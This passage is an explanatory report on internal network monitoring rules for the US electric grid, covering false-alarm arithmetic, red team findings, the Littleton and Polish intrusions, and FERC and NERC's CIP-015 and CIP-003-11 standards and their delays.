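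If an intruder is already in the network when monitoring begins, the software may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. For example, it may accept a malicious program's nightly contact with the password server as part of the baseline. Axelsson also warned that an attacker could deliberately train a system to accept malicious activity.

An intruder with stolen credentials may produce no new pattern of network activity if they use an administrator's account from the administrator's own computer, during working hours, to reach the usual servers.

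Network sensors also cannot record what happens inside a single machine. An intruder can copy passwords from a computer's memory without sending anything over the network, so only software on that computer could detect the copying as it happens.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a network generates 10 million flow records a day, 10 of which come from an intruder. The detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in every 100,000 harmless flows. It therefore raises about 100 false alerts and 9 real ones a day, so about 8 percent of its alerts are real.

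Bayes' theorem gives the same result. If I stands for a malicious flow and A for an alert, the probability that an alert is real is:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

= (0.000001 × 0.9) / (0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.999999 × 0.00001)

≈ 0.083

Harmless flows outnumber malicious ones by a million to one, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of attacks the detector catches:

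| Detector | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| Catches all 10 malicious flows | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Flags 1 in 1,000,000 harmless flows | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Flags 1 in 10,000 harmless flows | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge a test for it, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson applied the idea to a small computer installation with a million log entries a day, 20 of them affected by two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be.

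Axelsson also looked at studies of people who ran industrial plants such as power stations and steel mills. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. More than 90 percent of the alarms from the detector in the illustration are false.

He then compared his requirements with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors came close to meeting the requirements, but their detection rates fell sharply against attacks that were new to them. His arithmetic applies to any detector, but these tests date from the 1990s and did not involve industrial control networks, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a modern sensor in a substation would perform.

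The 8 percent figure can understate how useful monitoring is, because all nine real alerts come from the same intruder and the analyst may need to recognize only one of them. An analyst who picked 20 of the 109 alerts at random would have about an 85 percent chance of opening at least one real alert.

However, an intruder is not active every day. If one were active on only ten days of the year, the analyst would receive about 36,500 false alerts and 90 real ones, or about 1 real alert in 400. The analyst might stop taking alerts seriously before a real one arrived.

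False alarms are easier to manage on a network with little traffic. At the same false-alarm rate, a substation that produced 10,000 flow records a day would have about one false alert every ten days, and an analyst could investigate each one properly. A utility with hundreds of such substations would still have dozens of false alerts a day.

Before FERC approved CIP-015-1, five trade associations told the agency they opposed extending monitoring beyond the perimeter, partly because utilities might need separate tools inside and outside it. They said this could increase false alarms and cause "alert fatigue".

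### What CISA's red teams found

A red team tests an organization's defenses by attacking it with permission. In February 2023, CISA (2023) published the results of one such test at a large critical infrastructure organization that CISA described as having a "mature cyber posture". The red team first tried to enter the network and remain hidden. OODA Loop reports that the team then tried to provoke a response from the organization's staff or security systems.

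The test took place in 2022 at the organization's request. According to The CyberWire's *CISA Alert AA23-059A* (2023), the team gained lasting access to the network, moved between sites, and reached systems next to the sensitive business systems it was targeting. It failed to enter one sensitive system because that system required a second proof of identity.

When FERC approved CIP-015-1, it cited CISA's finding that insufficient network monitoring had helped the team avoid detection. The test supports FERC's view that even a well-defended organization can miss lateral movement. It is weaker evidence about the grid because the team targeted business systems. The only barrier known to have stopped the team was also an access control, which internal monitoring does not provide.

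In a later test at another critical infrastructure organization, a red team got closer to industrial equipment. CISA (2024) reported that the team had compromised a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins on a Windows network, and a human-machine interface, the screen staff use to follow industrial equipment. Tests like these can expose weaknesses at one organization, but they cannot show how often better monitoring would have caught a red team.

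### Littleton: a call from the FBI

On a Friday in November 2023, a caller from the FBI told Nick Lawler that hackers had broken into the utility he managed in Littleton, Massachusetts. Lawler suspected a scam until federal agents arrived at his office on Monday, according to the American Public Power Association. The utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China. China denies hacking US critical infrastructure.

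The utility serves a small town and is not part of the bulk electric system, so the CIP standards did not require it to monitor anything. But it had begun installing sensors with federal support, and Lawler said they had been in place for a month or two before the call. The sensors had not alerted him to the intrusion, but after the call they helped the utility work out where the attackers had gone and when.

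The utility was still installing the monitoring system when the compromise was discovered, according to a case study by Dragos (2025), which supplied the system. The utility then sped up the installation. Dragos found that the intruder had moved between machines using remote desktop and Windows file-sharing connections.

The intruder was hard to spot because it installed no malware. It got in through a weakness in a firewall, stole login credentials and posed as an employee, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. The utility had a "flat" network, so anyone with administrator credentials could reach all of it.

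WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) dates the intrusion to February 2023, months before the utility installed its sensors, so any baseline the system had begun to learn could have included the intruder's activity. The installation was also incomplete, so the Littleton case is not a fair test of whether a working system would have detected the intrusion. It is better evidence that recorded traffic helps an investigation once someone knows to look.

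SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports the intruder's *dwell time*, the period between entry and discovery. The 300-day figure comes from Dragos, which sells monitoring systems and benefits when long dwell times alarm utilities. CBS News reports that Chinese hackers had been on some American networks for at least five years.

These figures come from individual intrusions and are not an average for electric utilities. They also exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet.

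### Poland: two plants, two warnings

On December 29, 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos linked them to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The attackers damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms and cut communication with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers also reset the firewalls to factory settings, and investigators could not recover complete logs from any of the firewalls.

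The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. The attackers tried to erase data on its computers with a program that antivirus software did not recognize. The company also had endpoint detection software, which runs on each computer and monitors how programs behave. This software raised an alert when the program began to change decoy files, and it halted the erasure on more than 100 machines.

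The protection that worked was on the computers themselves. This intruder might have been hard to find earlier through network monitoring, because the intruder used standard Windows tools and took the same route as authorized staff, who used remote desktop to log into an intermediate machine and then connected to other systems.

The plant still had opportunities to detect the intruder. CERT Polska found signs of suspicious activity there from March 2025, about nine months before the attack, but could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible for all of it. The attackers later added a firewall rule that allowed traffic to a chosen device and turned off logging for that traffic. A separate sensor on the internal network could have kept recording the traffic because it would not have relied on the firewall's logs.

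The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, offers a stronger case for network monitoring. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the attack to a wind farm. The intruder broke into the farm's firewall and then into a cellular router, which gave access to a private mobile network run by the local grid operator. The intruder used that network to reach a controller at the heat and power plant. The controller still had its default password.

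The intruder then spent a week exploring the plant's network. On Sunday, December 21, the compromised controller scanned the network for industrial devices, and on December 25 it connected to three Siemens controllers. On December 29, the intruder stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators restored the plant quickly, and customers did not lose heat.

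Nobody at the plant recognized the attack at first. Contractors were doing maintenance, and the company assumed one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected a cyberattack because it knew of the other incidents that day.

A controller that starts scanning its own network would trigger the first alert on Netresec's list. Netresec's use of the case to argue for monitoring is persuasive because the scan left a clear trace eight days before the attack. But someone would still have had to notice the alert on the Sunday before Christmas and take it seriously.

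Recorded traffic would also have helped the investigators, who took more than three months to reconstruct the attack. To restart the plant, staff reset the damaged controllers to factory settings, which deleted their logs. The intruder had disabled the controller used to get in, and investigators could not recover its data either. A full copy of the traffic, stored where the intruder could not reach it, would still have been available.

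### What happens after an alert

An alert stops nothing by itself, and CIP-015-1 does not require a utility to block an intruder.

At the larger Polish plant, endpoint software had detected a likely attempt to steal credentials earlier in 2025, but an intruder still copied the database of the organization's accounts that July. In December, the same kind of software automatically blocked the erasure program.

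Automatic blocking is riskier on a control network. In the illustration above, a system that blocked every flow it flagged would interrupt about 100 legitimate exchanges a day, and one of them might carry an operator's urgent command. A utility could limit automatic blocking to a few clear signs of attack, such as contact with a decoy machine, and leave the other decisions to people.

Those people may choose not to act immediately. In Littleton, federal officials wanted to keep watching the intruder to learn about the group's methods. CBS News describes the utility as safe while they watched, but the American Public Power Association says the utility's networks remained vulnerable for about another month. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch and isolated the most important parts from each other.

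The value of an alert also depends on how quickly an intruder can do harm or, in the case of model weights, copy them. At the smaller Polish plant, an alert about the scan on December 21 would have given staff eight days to respond. An alert when the intruder returned at about 5:30 a.m. on December 29 would have given them about an hour and a half before the disruption began. Without an alert, staff started repairs at about 7:30 a.m., and the intruder remained active on the network until about 10:10 a.m.

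## 2025 and 2026: monitoring extended past the perimeter

On June 26, 2025, FERC approved CIP-015-1 in Order No. 907 but found that the standard did not fully comply with its 2023 directive. NERC had limited monitoring to networks inside the electronic security perimeter, which left out machines outside it that help control access. NERC added those machines in CIP-015-2, which FERC approved in August 2026. Utilities have until October 2031 to comply fully. In March 2026, FERC also approved a more flexible definition of the perimeter and a rule on detecting malicious communications at low impact sites.

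### Why FERC approved a standard it found incomplete

FERC called CIP-015-1 "largely responsive" to its 2023 order and thought it would help utilities detect and respond to attacks inside the perimeter. FERC approved the standard and ordered changes to it, which kept the first compliance date in place. Sending the standard back would have left utilities with no internal monitoring requirement while NERC rewrote it.

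FERC objected to the scope of CIP-015-1. In the running example, the control center's password server is outside the perimeter. Operators can't log in without it, so the firewall has to let its messages through. An intruder who took over the server could use it to enter the control network through what FERC called "a trusted communication". CIP-015-1 did not require the utility to monitor the traffic the intruder would use to reach the server.

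FERC said it had "purposefully" used the term "CIP-networked environment" in 2023 to cover more than the perimeter. NERC's drafters had read it more narrowly, and their *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025) explains why. The 2023 order did not define the term or specifically mention EACMS and PACS, and most industry commenters thought it excluded those systems when they were outside the perimeter. The drafters also pointed out that CIP-005 already requires utilities to look for malicious communications at access points, and that there might be cheaper ways to improve reliability than monitoring more systems.

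The drafters' complaint about the wording was fair, since FERC clarified the term only after NERC, the ISO/RTO Council and the trade associations asked it to. Their point about CIP-005 is weaker, because detection tools at an access point check for malicious messages, and a login approved by a compromised password server may look legitimate.

NERC did not oppose the extension. It told FERC that monitoring EACMS and PACS outside the perimeter could bring "additional reliability benefits". A committee representing the New England states also supported the change.

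### The three kinds of network segment

FERC said the CIP-networked environment does not cover a utility's whole network. It covers the systems inside the perimeter and three kinds of network segment outside it:

- **Segments connected to EACMS and PACS**, such as the link between the password server and the perimeter's firewall.
- **Segments between EACMS and PACS**, such as a link between the password server and the computer that controls the badge readers.
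- **Segments internal to EACMS or PACS**, such as a link on which two password servers copy account records to each other.

NERC had asked about two borderline cases: traffic between a physical access control system and its controllers, and traffic to and from EACMS that only monitor access. FERC included both. The utility in the example would therefore have to watch messages between its badge computer and the controllers that unlock its doors.

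OpenPolicy wanted FERC to include information technology more broadly, along with internet-connected devices. FERC said this was outside the scope of the proceeding, which dealt with control environments. An intruder can therefore still start on an office computer that the monitoring rule doesn't cover. In August 2025, FERC further clarified the term in Order No. 907-A.

### The trade associations' objections

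Five trade associations opposed the extension. They wanted utilities to concentrate on the "most critical environment", meaning networks inside the perimeter, because budgets, equipment and trained staff were limited. FERC replied that an intruder in that environment could move around undetected for a long time, but CIP-015-1 already required monitoring there. Its stronger argument was that the passwords and other information in access control systems are known targets, and that stealing them can let an intruder into the perimeter.

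FERC said the associations had provided no evidence that wider monitoring would be expensive and inefficient. It believed the benefits would outweigh the costs but did not estimate either. The order's cost figures cover only paperwork for CIP-015-1, at about 340 hours, or $29,000, per company in each of the first three years. They do not include the cost of sensors or of the analysts who investigate alerts.

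When the associations warned about alert fatigue, FERC replied that utilities could set alert thresholds and use baselines so that they received alerts only about traffic with signs of malicious intent. This is optimistic, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but also makes a quiet intruder easier to miss, and someone who controls a password server can make much of their activity look routine.

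As a fallback, the associations asked FERC to let NERC's drafters focus on the riskiest systems. They argued that an intruder could do more harm with a system that controls access than with one that only monitors it, such as a system that collects security logs. FERC rejected the distinction, reasoning that an intruder who can read those logs may learn how the utility controls access and use that information to set up a trusted connection. FERC accepted that this could take "one or more additional steps", so its argument shows that monitoring systems need protection, but not that they are as risky as systems that control access.

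The associations' other proposal was to study the threat after utilities had put CIP-015-1 into practice. FERC thought the threat was already well established, and cited three pieces of evidence:

- Volt Typhoon had copied the database of an identity and access management system, which could help it reach equipment that controls substations.
- In 2024, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting flaws in certain virtual private networks, a type of EACMS that electricity companies use.
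- Two of the three incidents in NERC's 2024 report on grid cybersecurity were attempts to compromise EACMS outside the perimeter.

Three incidents are too few to show how common such attacks are, and two of them were attempts. But the first compliance date for CIP-015-1 is October 2028, so waiting for a study could have delayed the extension by years. FERC declined to say in advance whether utilities should get temporary relief from penalties.

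NERC had asked for at least 12 months to write the changes because it was already working on 82 other FERC directives. The associations wanted NERC to set its own deadline, partly because a separate project on cloud services might change the definition of EACMS. FERC gave NERC 12 months from September 2, 2025, and said NERC could ask for more time.

The associations lost the argument about which systems the rule should cover, but FERC left each utility considerable freedom to decide where to put its sensors. At the ISO/RTO Council's request, it confirmed that utilities could still use a "risk-based rationale" to choose what to monitor.

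### What CIP-015-2 requires

CIP-015-1 defined the area to monitor by its location, as the networks inside a perimeter. In the December 2025 draft of CIP-015-2, NERC replaced this with a list of systems. Utilities had to monitor traffic between any of the following:

- high impact BES Cyber Systems
- medium impact BES Cyber Systems with external routable connectivity
- the EACMS, PACS and Protected Cyber Assets associated with those systems
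- the "shared cyber infrastructure" that supports any of them

The three parts of R1 did not change, so a utility can still choose its own data feeds, and the weakness in the hypothetical audit remains. A utility could monitor the busiest switch outside its perimeter and miss the one an intruder uses.

Shared cyber infrastructure is the physical machines that run virtual ones. A virtual machine is a software version of a computer, and one physical host can run several. The utility might run its password server and a backup of its control server as virtual machines on the same host, and an intruder who took over the host could interfere with both. In an earlier project on virtualization, NERC (2021) warned that someone with access to the management console could create, delete or reconfigure virtual servers and firewalls.

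Virtual machines can also be harder to monitor. Messages between two of them on the same host may never leave it, so a tap on a network cable could miss them. To capture those messages, the utility would need to collect traffic inside the host.

The December draft left out three types of traffic:

- traffic to or from "non-CIP devices", such as an office laptop
- traffic to or from low impact systems
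- traffic between separate perimeters, such as commands from the control center to the substation

The first exclusion matters because an intruder may reach the password server directly from an office laptop. Under the draft, the utility would not have to monitor that connection, though it would have to monitor traffic between the password server and other covered machines. NERC treated virtual machines the same way. If a covered password server shared a host with an office program, the utility would not have to monitor traffic between the two.

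CIP-015-2 passed its final industry ballot on March 5, 2026, with "overwhelming industry support", according to Nozomi Networks' *Get Ready*. NERC filed it with FERC in June, more than two months before the deadline. Three companies in the Ameren utility group joined the proceeding but did not oppose the standard, and nobody filed a protest. The trade associations may have seen little point in repeating objections that FERC had already rejected, or may have been satisfied with the exclusions and the flexibility in R1.

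On August 10, 2026, the director of FERC's Office of Electric Reliability approved CIP-015-2 in docket RD26-6-000. The order was two pages long, according to *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, a post by the consulting firm Ampyx Cyber. NERC announced the approval a week later, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*.

### When utilities must comply

The letter order took effect on the day FERC issued it, but NERC's implementation plan sets when utilities must comply. CIP-015-2 takes effect on October 1, 2029, the later of two possible dates under the plan. That date is 12 months after CIP-015-1 takes effect. The other, October 1, 2027, is the start of the first calendar quarter at least 12 months after FERC's approval takes effect.

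Ampyx Cyber lists four dates:

| Date | What utilities must monitor |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | Networks inside the perimeter at control centers, under CIP-015-1 |
| October 1, 2029 | EACMS, PACS and supporting shared infrastructure for control centers, under CIP-015-2 |
| October 1, 2030 | Medium impact systems with external routable connectivity at other sites, with their Protected Cyber Assets and supporting shared infrastructure |
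| October 1, 2031 | EACMS, PACS and supporting shared infrastructure for those other sites |

CIP-015-1 retires in October 2029, when its replacement, CIP-015-2, takes effect. The new standard keeps the earlier one's October 2030 date for utilities to start monitoring inside substation perimeters. According to Ampyx Cyber, some utilities mistakenly thought the replacement gave them an extra year.

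The utility in the example would have to start by monitoring its control center network, then add the password server, the substation's relays, and finally the substation's own access control systems. The last deadline comes more than eight and a half years after FERC first ordered internal monitoring.

### A new definition of the perimeter

While NERC was extending monitoring beyond the perimeter, it was also changing what could count as a perimeter. On March 19, 2026, in Order No. 919, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards, four new terms and 18 revised definitions. The changes let utilities use virtual machines and other newer technology but do not require them to, according to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

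The old definition suited a group of physical machines on one network. It was a poor fit for virtual machines, which may not stay on a particular server, and for zero trust designs, where a checkpoint may protect a single program. NERC's drafters tried several approaches:

| Version | How it describes the boundary |
|---|---|
| Existing definition | "The logical border surrounding a network" to which BES Cyber Systems connect by a routable protocol |
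| January 2021 draft | Uses "the logical isolation" instead of the perimeter in the definition of a cyber security incident |
| August 2021 draft | Settings or policies that an EACMS uses to control which messages enter or leave a BES Cyber System |
| Approved in March 2026 | A border around a network, as before, or a boundary defined by access points |

The January wording, in NERC's *CIP Definitions and Exemptions Technical Rationale* (2021), suggests that the drafters were considering replacing the term "perimeter." By August, they had restored "perimeter" and given it a much broader meaning.

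Under the August draft, NERC would still have counted a conventional firewall at the edge of a network as a perimeter, but it would also have counted many short-lived checkpoints, each created when a user asked to reach a particular resource. A utility could combine the two. NERC's *CIP Virtualization Comments Received* (2021) records that the drafters thought their wording would make perimeters easier to document in a zero trust system, and that they asked the industry whether it agreed.

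The approved definition is more cautious because it keeps the old perimeter as one option. A utility can keep using an ordinary firewall or move its access checks closer to individual machines. The Edison Electric Institute, one of the trade associations that had opposed extending internal monitoring, supported the virtualization standards and said the technology could improve security by isolating systems from one another.

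Smaller perimeters create a problem for other rules. The drafters noticed that if each device had its own perimeter, two machines in the same room would be "external" to each other, which could bring more equipment under requirements that depend on external routable connectivity. They proposed in the August 2021 draft to define "external" as outside the site, such as a substation, instead of outside the perimeter.

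CIP-015-2 may have a similar problem, because its December 2025 draft excluded traffic between separate perimeters. A utility that put each control center server in its own perimeter could argue that it did not have to monitor traffic between the servers. CIP-005 would still require it to control that traffic at the access points. This setup might make it harder for an intruder to move between servers, but the utility would have less of a duty to detect an intruder who did.

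The revised standards become mandatory on July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026), a newsletter from one of NERC's regional enforcement bodies. Utilities can adopt them earlier.

### Detection at low impact sites

Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact, and CIP-015-2 does not cover them. FERC approved CIP-003-11, which adds some protections for low impact systems, on the same day that it approved the virtualization standards. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) describes three main changes: utilities must verify the identity of remote users, protect passwords and other login information in transit, and detect malicious communications to or between sites that outsiders can reach over a routable connection.

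The earlier rule required detection only for vendors' remote access. The new rule requires it for all traffic into or out of a low impact system, whether it comes from a vendor, an employee or another site. Version 5 of CIP-005 did not require such detection at medium impact substations, so in this respect the new rule is stricter for some low impact sites than version 5 was for more important ones.

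CIP-003-11 does not require a utility to monitor traffic between two devices inside the same low impact site. An intruder who gets into the site's network could move between them without triggering any detection the rule requires.

Two individual commenters wanted FERC to ask for more. Tammer Haddad criticized the standard's "detection-only approach" and said intruders could persist and spread if utilities did not respond to what they detected. He wanted FERC to send the standard back to NERC to add response requirements, and to support shared security centers for small utilities. Michael Ravnitzky asked for response deadlines and for network segmentation or an equivalent protection.

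FERC declined to make its approval depend on these changes. It noted that utilities must already have plans to identify, classify and respond to cyber security incidents at low impact sites. It also pointed to a January 2026 NERC roadmap that recommends guidance on better response plans. The roadmap sets no fixed dates for its recommendations. FERC encouraged NERC to consider deadlines, but it remains unclear when, or whether, utilities will face stricter response rules.

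Cost may help explain why FERC accepted a limited rule. All 1,673 US companies subject to the CIP standards must comply with CIP-003-11. FERC estimated that each of the 406 small companies would spend about $19,000 implementing it, plus about $15,000 on paperwork over three years. Full internal monitoring at low impact sites could cost much more, because many sites would need their own sensors.

### One intrusion under three rules

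Suppose the company that made the utility's relays has a support account for remote maintenance. An intruder steals the account's password and takes over a session after the vendor's technician has supplied the second proof of identity. The intruder then makes five moves:

1. From the vendor's laptop, the intruder uses the session to reach the Intermediate System, which is outside the control center's perimeter.
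2. From there, the intruder exploits a software flaw to take over the password server, which is also outside the perimeter.
3. The intruder uses the password server to log into an operator's console inside the perimeter.
4. From the console, the intruder tells the control server to open a circuit breaker.
5. The control server sends the command to a relay at the substation.

The table compares what each rule requires the utility to monitor. It uses version 5 of CIP-005 and the December 2025 draft of CIP-015-2.

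| Move | CIP-005 | CIP-015-1 | CIP-015-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laptop to Intermediate System | No monitoring, but requires encryption and two proofs of identity | No | No, because the laptop is a non-CIP device |
| 2. Intermediate System to password server | No, because the traffic does not cross the perimeter | No | Yes |
| 3. Password server to console | Yes, for malicious communications at the access point | No | Yes |
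| 4. Console to control server | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Control server to relay | Yes, for malicious communications at the control center's access point | No | No, because the traffic runs between two perimeters |

The third row depends on how NERC interprets CIP-015-1. NERC says the standard applies only to communications between devices inside the perimeter, and the password server is outside. A sensor on the control center's main switch might record the connection anyway.

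Under CIP-005, the firewall would check the third move, but it has to allow traffic between the password server and the consoles. A detection tool might catch a known attack program but would probably miss a login with valid credentials. The fifth move is an ordinary command from a server the utility allows to send such commands, so it may also pass.

CIP-015-1 requires monitoring of the fourth move of the attack, when the intruder already controls a console and is about to open a breaker. The command to open it may look exactly like one from an operator. Even an analyst who noticed something odd would have little time to stop it.

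CIP-015-2 extends monitoring to the intruder's second and third moves, which gives the utility a better chance of detecting the intrusion. The Intermediate System normally contacts the password server to check logins, so an administrator session between them would be unusual. A connection from the password server to a console might also be unusual, if consoles normally initiate the connection. An analyst who investigated either one could find the intruder before any command reached the control server.

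The utility could still miss both moves. The attack on the password server might use the same encrypted connection as a normal login, or the utility might have no sensor on that part of the network. CIP-015-2 will not require the utility to monitor either move at its control center until October 2029.

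## Why rules that assume a breach came late

FERC approved the first mandatory CIP standards in Order No. 706 on January 18, 2008, and proposed requiring internal network monitoring on January 20, 2022. It issued no directive on the subject during those 14 years. The first deadline for utilities to comply is October 2028.

The delays before and after 2022 had different main causes. Before 2022, FERC and the industry mostly responded to the risk of a breach by strengthening defenses at the network perimeter, and left monitoring inside it voluntary. After 2022, most of the time went to buying and installing equipment. NERC's procedure and utilities' worries about penalties also contributed, but they explain little of the earlier delay. The difficulty of auditing detection played some part in both periods.

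### Where the months went

The table gives the time between stages for both monitoring standards, in months.

| Stage | CIP-015-1 | CIP-015-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's proposal to its order | 12 | 9 |
| Order to NERC's filing | 17 | 12 |
| Filing to FERC's approval | 12 | 1 |
| Approval to first compliance date | 39 | 38 |
| **Proposal to first compliance date** | **80** | **60** |
| **Proposal to last compliance date** | **104** | **84** |

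The 14 years before the first proposal were about twice as long as the six years and eight months from that proposal to the first compliance date, so drafting and voting alone do not explain most of the delay.

FERC's two stages for CIP-015-1 took 24 months in total, longer than the 17 months NERC took to write, pass and file the standard. The wait between approval and the first compliance date makes up nearly half of the 80-month total.

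### Detection is hard to audit

An auditor can check a perimeter against the utility's list of access points, but detection is harder to check. If a monitoring system raises no alerts for a year, the records look the same whether nobody broke in or the system missed an intruder.

FERC left low impact systems out of its 2023 order partly because it agreed, in paragraph 68, that a monitoring rule for all of them "could be difficult to scope, implement, or audit". Utilities did not have to list their low impact systems individually or draw electronic security perimeters around them, so an auditor would not have known which devices a utility should be monitoring or where the monitored network ended. The Midwestern standards review group added that analysts would have the same problem, because they need an inventory of devices to compare the traffic with.

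FERC also asked in its 2022 proposal whether it made sense to require monitoring inside low impact networks when the rules did not yet require it at their edges. The CIP-003-11 standard, which FERC (2026) approved, started with detection at the edge. FERC could require this form of detection at low impact sites, but it depends on outside connections, which are easier to list than internal traffic.

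Auditability is a weaker explanation of the delay for high and medium impact systems. Utilities had already identified these systems and put perimeters around the ones with routable connections. Version 5 of the standards also required a method for detecting malicious communications at control centers' access points. Detecting them takes judgment too, but an auditor could check that the utility had a method and used it. NERC took the same approach to internal traffic in CIP-015-1, and could have done so in 2013.

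A requirement to monitor internal traffic might have been too vague to enforce. The trade associations told FERC in 2022 that establishing a baseline of legitimate traffic involves significant judgments specific to internal monitoring. FERC had already rejected other wording in version 5 as unclear. But when the industry opposed extra layers of security in 2007, it objected mainly on operational grounds, not because they would be hard to audit. The difficulty of auditing an internal rule probably made it less attractive before 2022, but there is little sign that this was the deciding reason.

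### Ballots, and an agency that cannot write the text

FERC can order a standard but can't write one, and the companies that must comply vote on the wording. This slowed CIP-015-1, which went through four ballots.

The second standard moved faster. According to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), NERC opened the project on June 26, 2025, the day FERC ordered the extension. It posted a draft on December 1 and closed the final ballot on March 5, 2026, just over eight months after opening the project, with 87.33 percent approval. NERC's board adopted the standard more than three months later, on June 17.

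NERC had told FERC that a longer deadline would allow time for a technical conference before drafting, but it filed within FERC's 12-month deadline. The drafters had an easier job the second time because they were amending an existing standard and FERC had told them which systems to add. This suggests that the ballot is slowest when an order's scope is unclear.

Procedure also affected the longest stage, compliance. NERC's drafters, most of whom come from the industry, proposed the compliance periods for CIP-015-1, and FERC accepted them. Companies that would have to buy the equipment therefore had a say in how long they had to comply.

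None of this explains why FERC issued no directive before 2023. FERC has had the power to order standards since 2005, and used it for supply-chain risks in 2016. NERC's process also allows a written request to start a standard without a FERC order. A backlog is a more plausible procedural reason. NERC spent until 2013 revising its standards to comply with Order No. 706, and when FERC approved version 5, it gave NERC four more areas to work on. However, NERC was able to develop the supply-chain standards despite this backlog.

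### The pipeline comparison

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, can write binding rules itself and, in urgent cases, issue them without first asking for public comment. Its response to the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline shows how much faster a regulator with these powers can move.

Colonial shut down its pipeline on May 7, 2021. Three weeks later, TSA issued a directive that required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and review their practices for gaps. In July 2021, TSA issued a second directive that required specific measures against ransomware and other attacks.

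Operators complained that the second directive was too prescriptive and did not suit industrial equipment. In July 2022, TSA replaced it with one based on outcomes. Operators had to segment their networks, control access, patch their systems and continuously monitor critical systems for threats and anomalies. Each operator had to submit its plan for doing this to TSA for approval.

TSA had written a monitoring requirement within 14 months of the attack. FERC cited the same attack when arguing for internal monitoring but did not approve a standard until about four years afterward. No utility has to comply until more than seven years after the attack.

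TSA's speed had drawbacks. Operators found its main directive unworkable, and TSA had to rewrite it within a year. The directives also expire after about a year unless TSA renews them, and TSA did not propose permanent rules until November 2024. FERC moved more slowly and still ordered changes to CIP-015-1 on the day it approved the standard, but those changes extended a rule that utilities had already accepted.

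The comparison suggests that procedure helps explain the delay after 2022 but is a weaker explanation for the years before. TSA had broad authority over transportation security, including pipelines, for almost two decades before the Colonial attack. It could have written cybersecurity rules without an industry vote, but it relied on voluntary guidelines until a major pipeline shut down.

### Penalties and duties that utilities can be sure of meeting

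A utility can face a penalty for violating a CIP requirement, so it has reason to prefer requirements it knows it can meet. It can confirm that a firewall port is closed, but it can't be certain of detecting an intruder who uses a stolen password.

When FERC proposed extending monitoring beyond the perimeter, five trade associations asked it to support NERC in establishing a "noncompliance abeyance period", during which NERC would hold off on enforcement against possible violations (Order No. 907, paragraph 41). They cited the complexity of monitoring and their limited resources. FERC said it would not prejudge the need for such a period.

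NERC had told FERC in November 2024 that, while developing each new or modified standard, it would consider whether the standard was a good candidate for an abeyance period.

A period without penalties could improve security. A utility with new sensors will probably discover that some are in the wrong place or fail to decode certain messages. If records of these problems could lead to a penalty, staff have a reason to keep fewer records. However, the compliance schedule already gives every utility more than three years to install and test its equipment before an auditor can cite the utility.

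The request is good evidence that companies worried about penalties, but not that they would have blocked the rule without relief. CIP-015-2 won a large majority after FERC had declined to promise relief.

Concern about penalties shows more clearly in the wording of CIP-015-1, where NERC's drafters settled for requiring detection methods rather than continuous monitoring. These choices made the standard easier to comply with but did not obviously delay it, and they may have saved time by winning votes.

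The evidence for the years before 2022 is indirect because there was no proposed monitoring rule for utilities to oppose. Most commenters on FERC's 2020 inquiry said the existing standards were adequate. That is consistent with wanting to avoid new liabilities, but they may simply have believed what they said.

### Equipment, staff and cost

The trade associations told FERC in 2022 that some large companies had several hundred physical locations across several states. To monitor them, a company would have to install new or upgraded network equipment, increase connectivity, deploy several monitoring devices and combine their data. TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, said low impact systems were so varied that they would need customized installations and highly specialized staff.

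These practical problems best explain the 39 months between the approval of CIP-015-1 and its first compliance date. They also help explain why FERC left out medium impact systems without outside connections. The American Public Power Association, one of the five trade groups, said the final order partly responded to the groups' concerns.

FERC's own figures say little about the size of the problem. For the 2023 order, its estimate of the paperwork was a placeholder of one hour, at a cost of $91. The 2025 order has a fuller estimate of the paperwork for CIP-015-1:

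| Document | Hours per company, each year for three years |
|---|---|
| Monitoring process | 40 |
| Data feeds and the reasons for choosing them | 60 |
| Anomalous events and the baseline used to detect them | 60 |
| Methods for evaluating anomalies, responding and escalating | 60 |
| Data retention | 60 |
| Data protection | 60 |
| **Total** | **340** |

For 400 companies, this comes to 136,000 hours and about $11.6 million a year. FERC used an hourly rate of $85, based on wages for legal staff, electrical engineers and office workers, but not security analysts. The estimate assumes that companies will document a baseline, although the standard does not explicitly require one.

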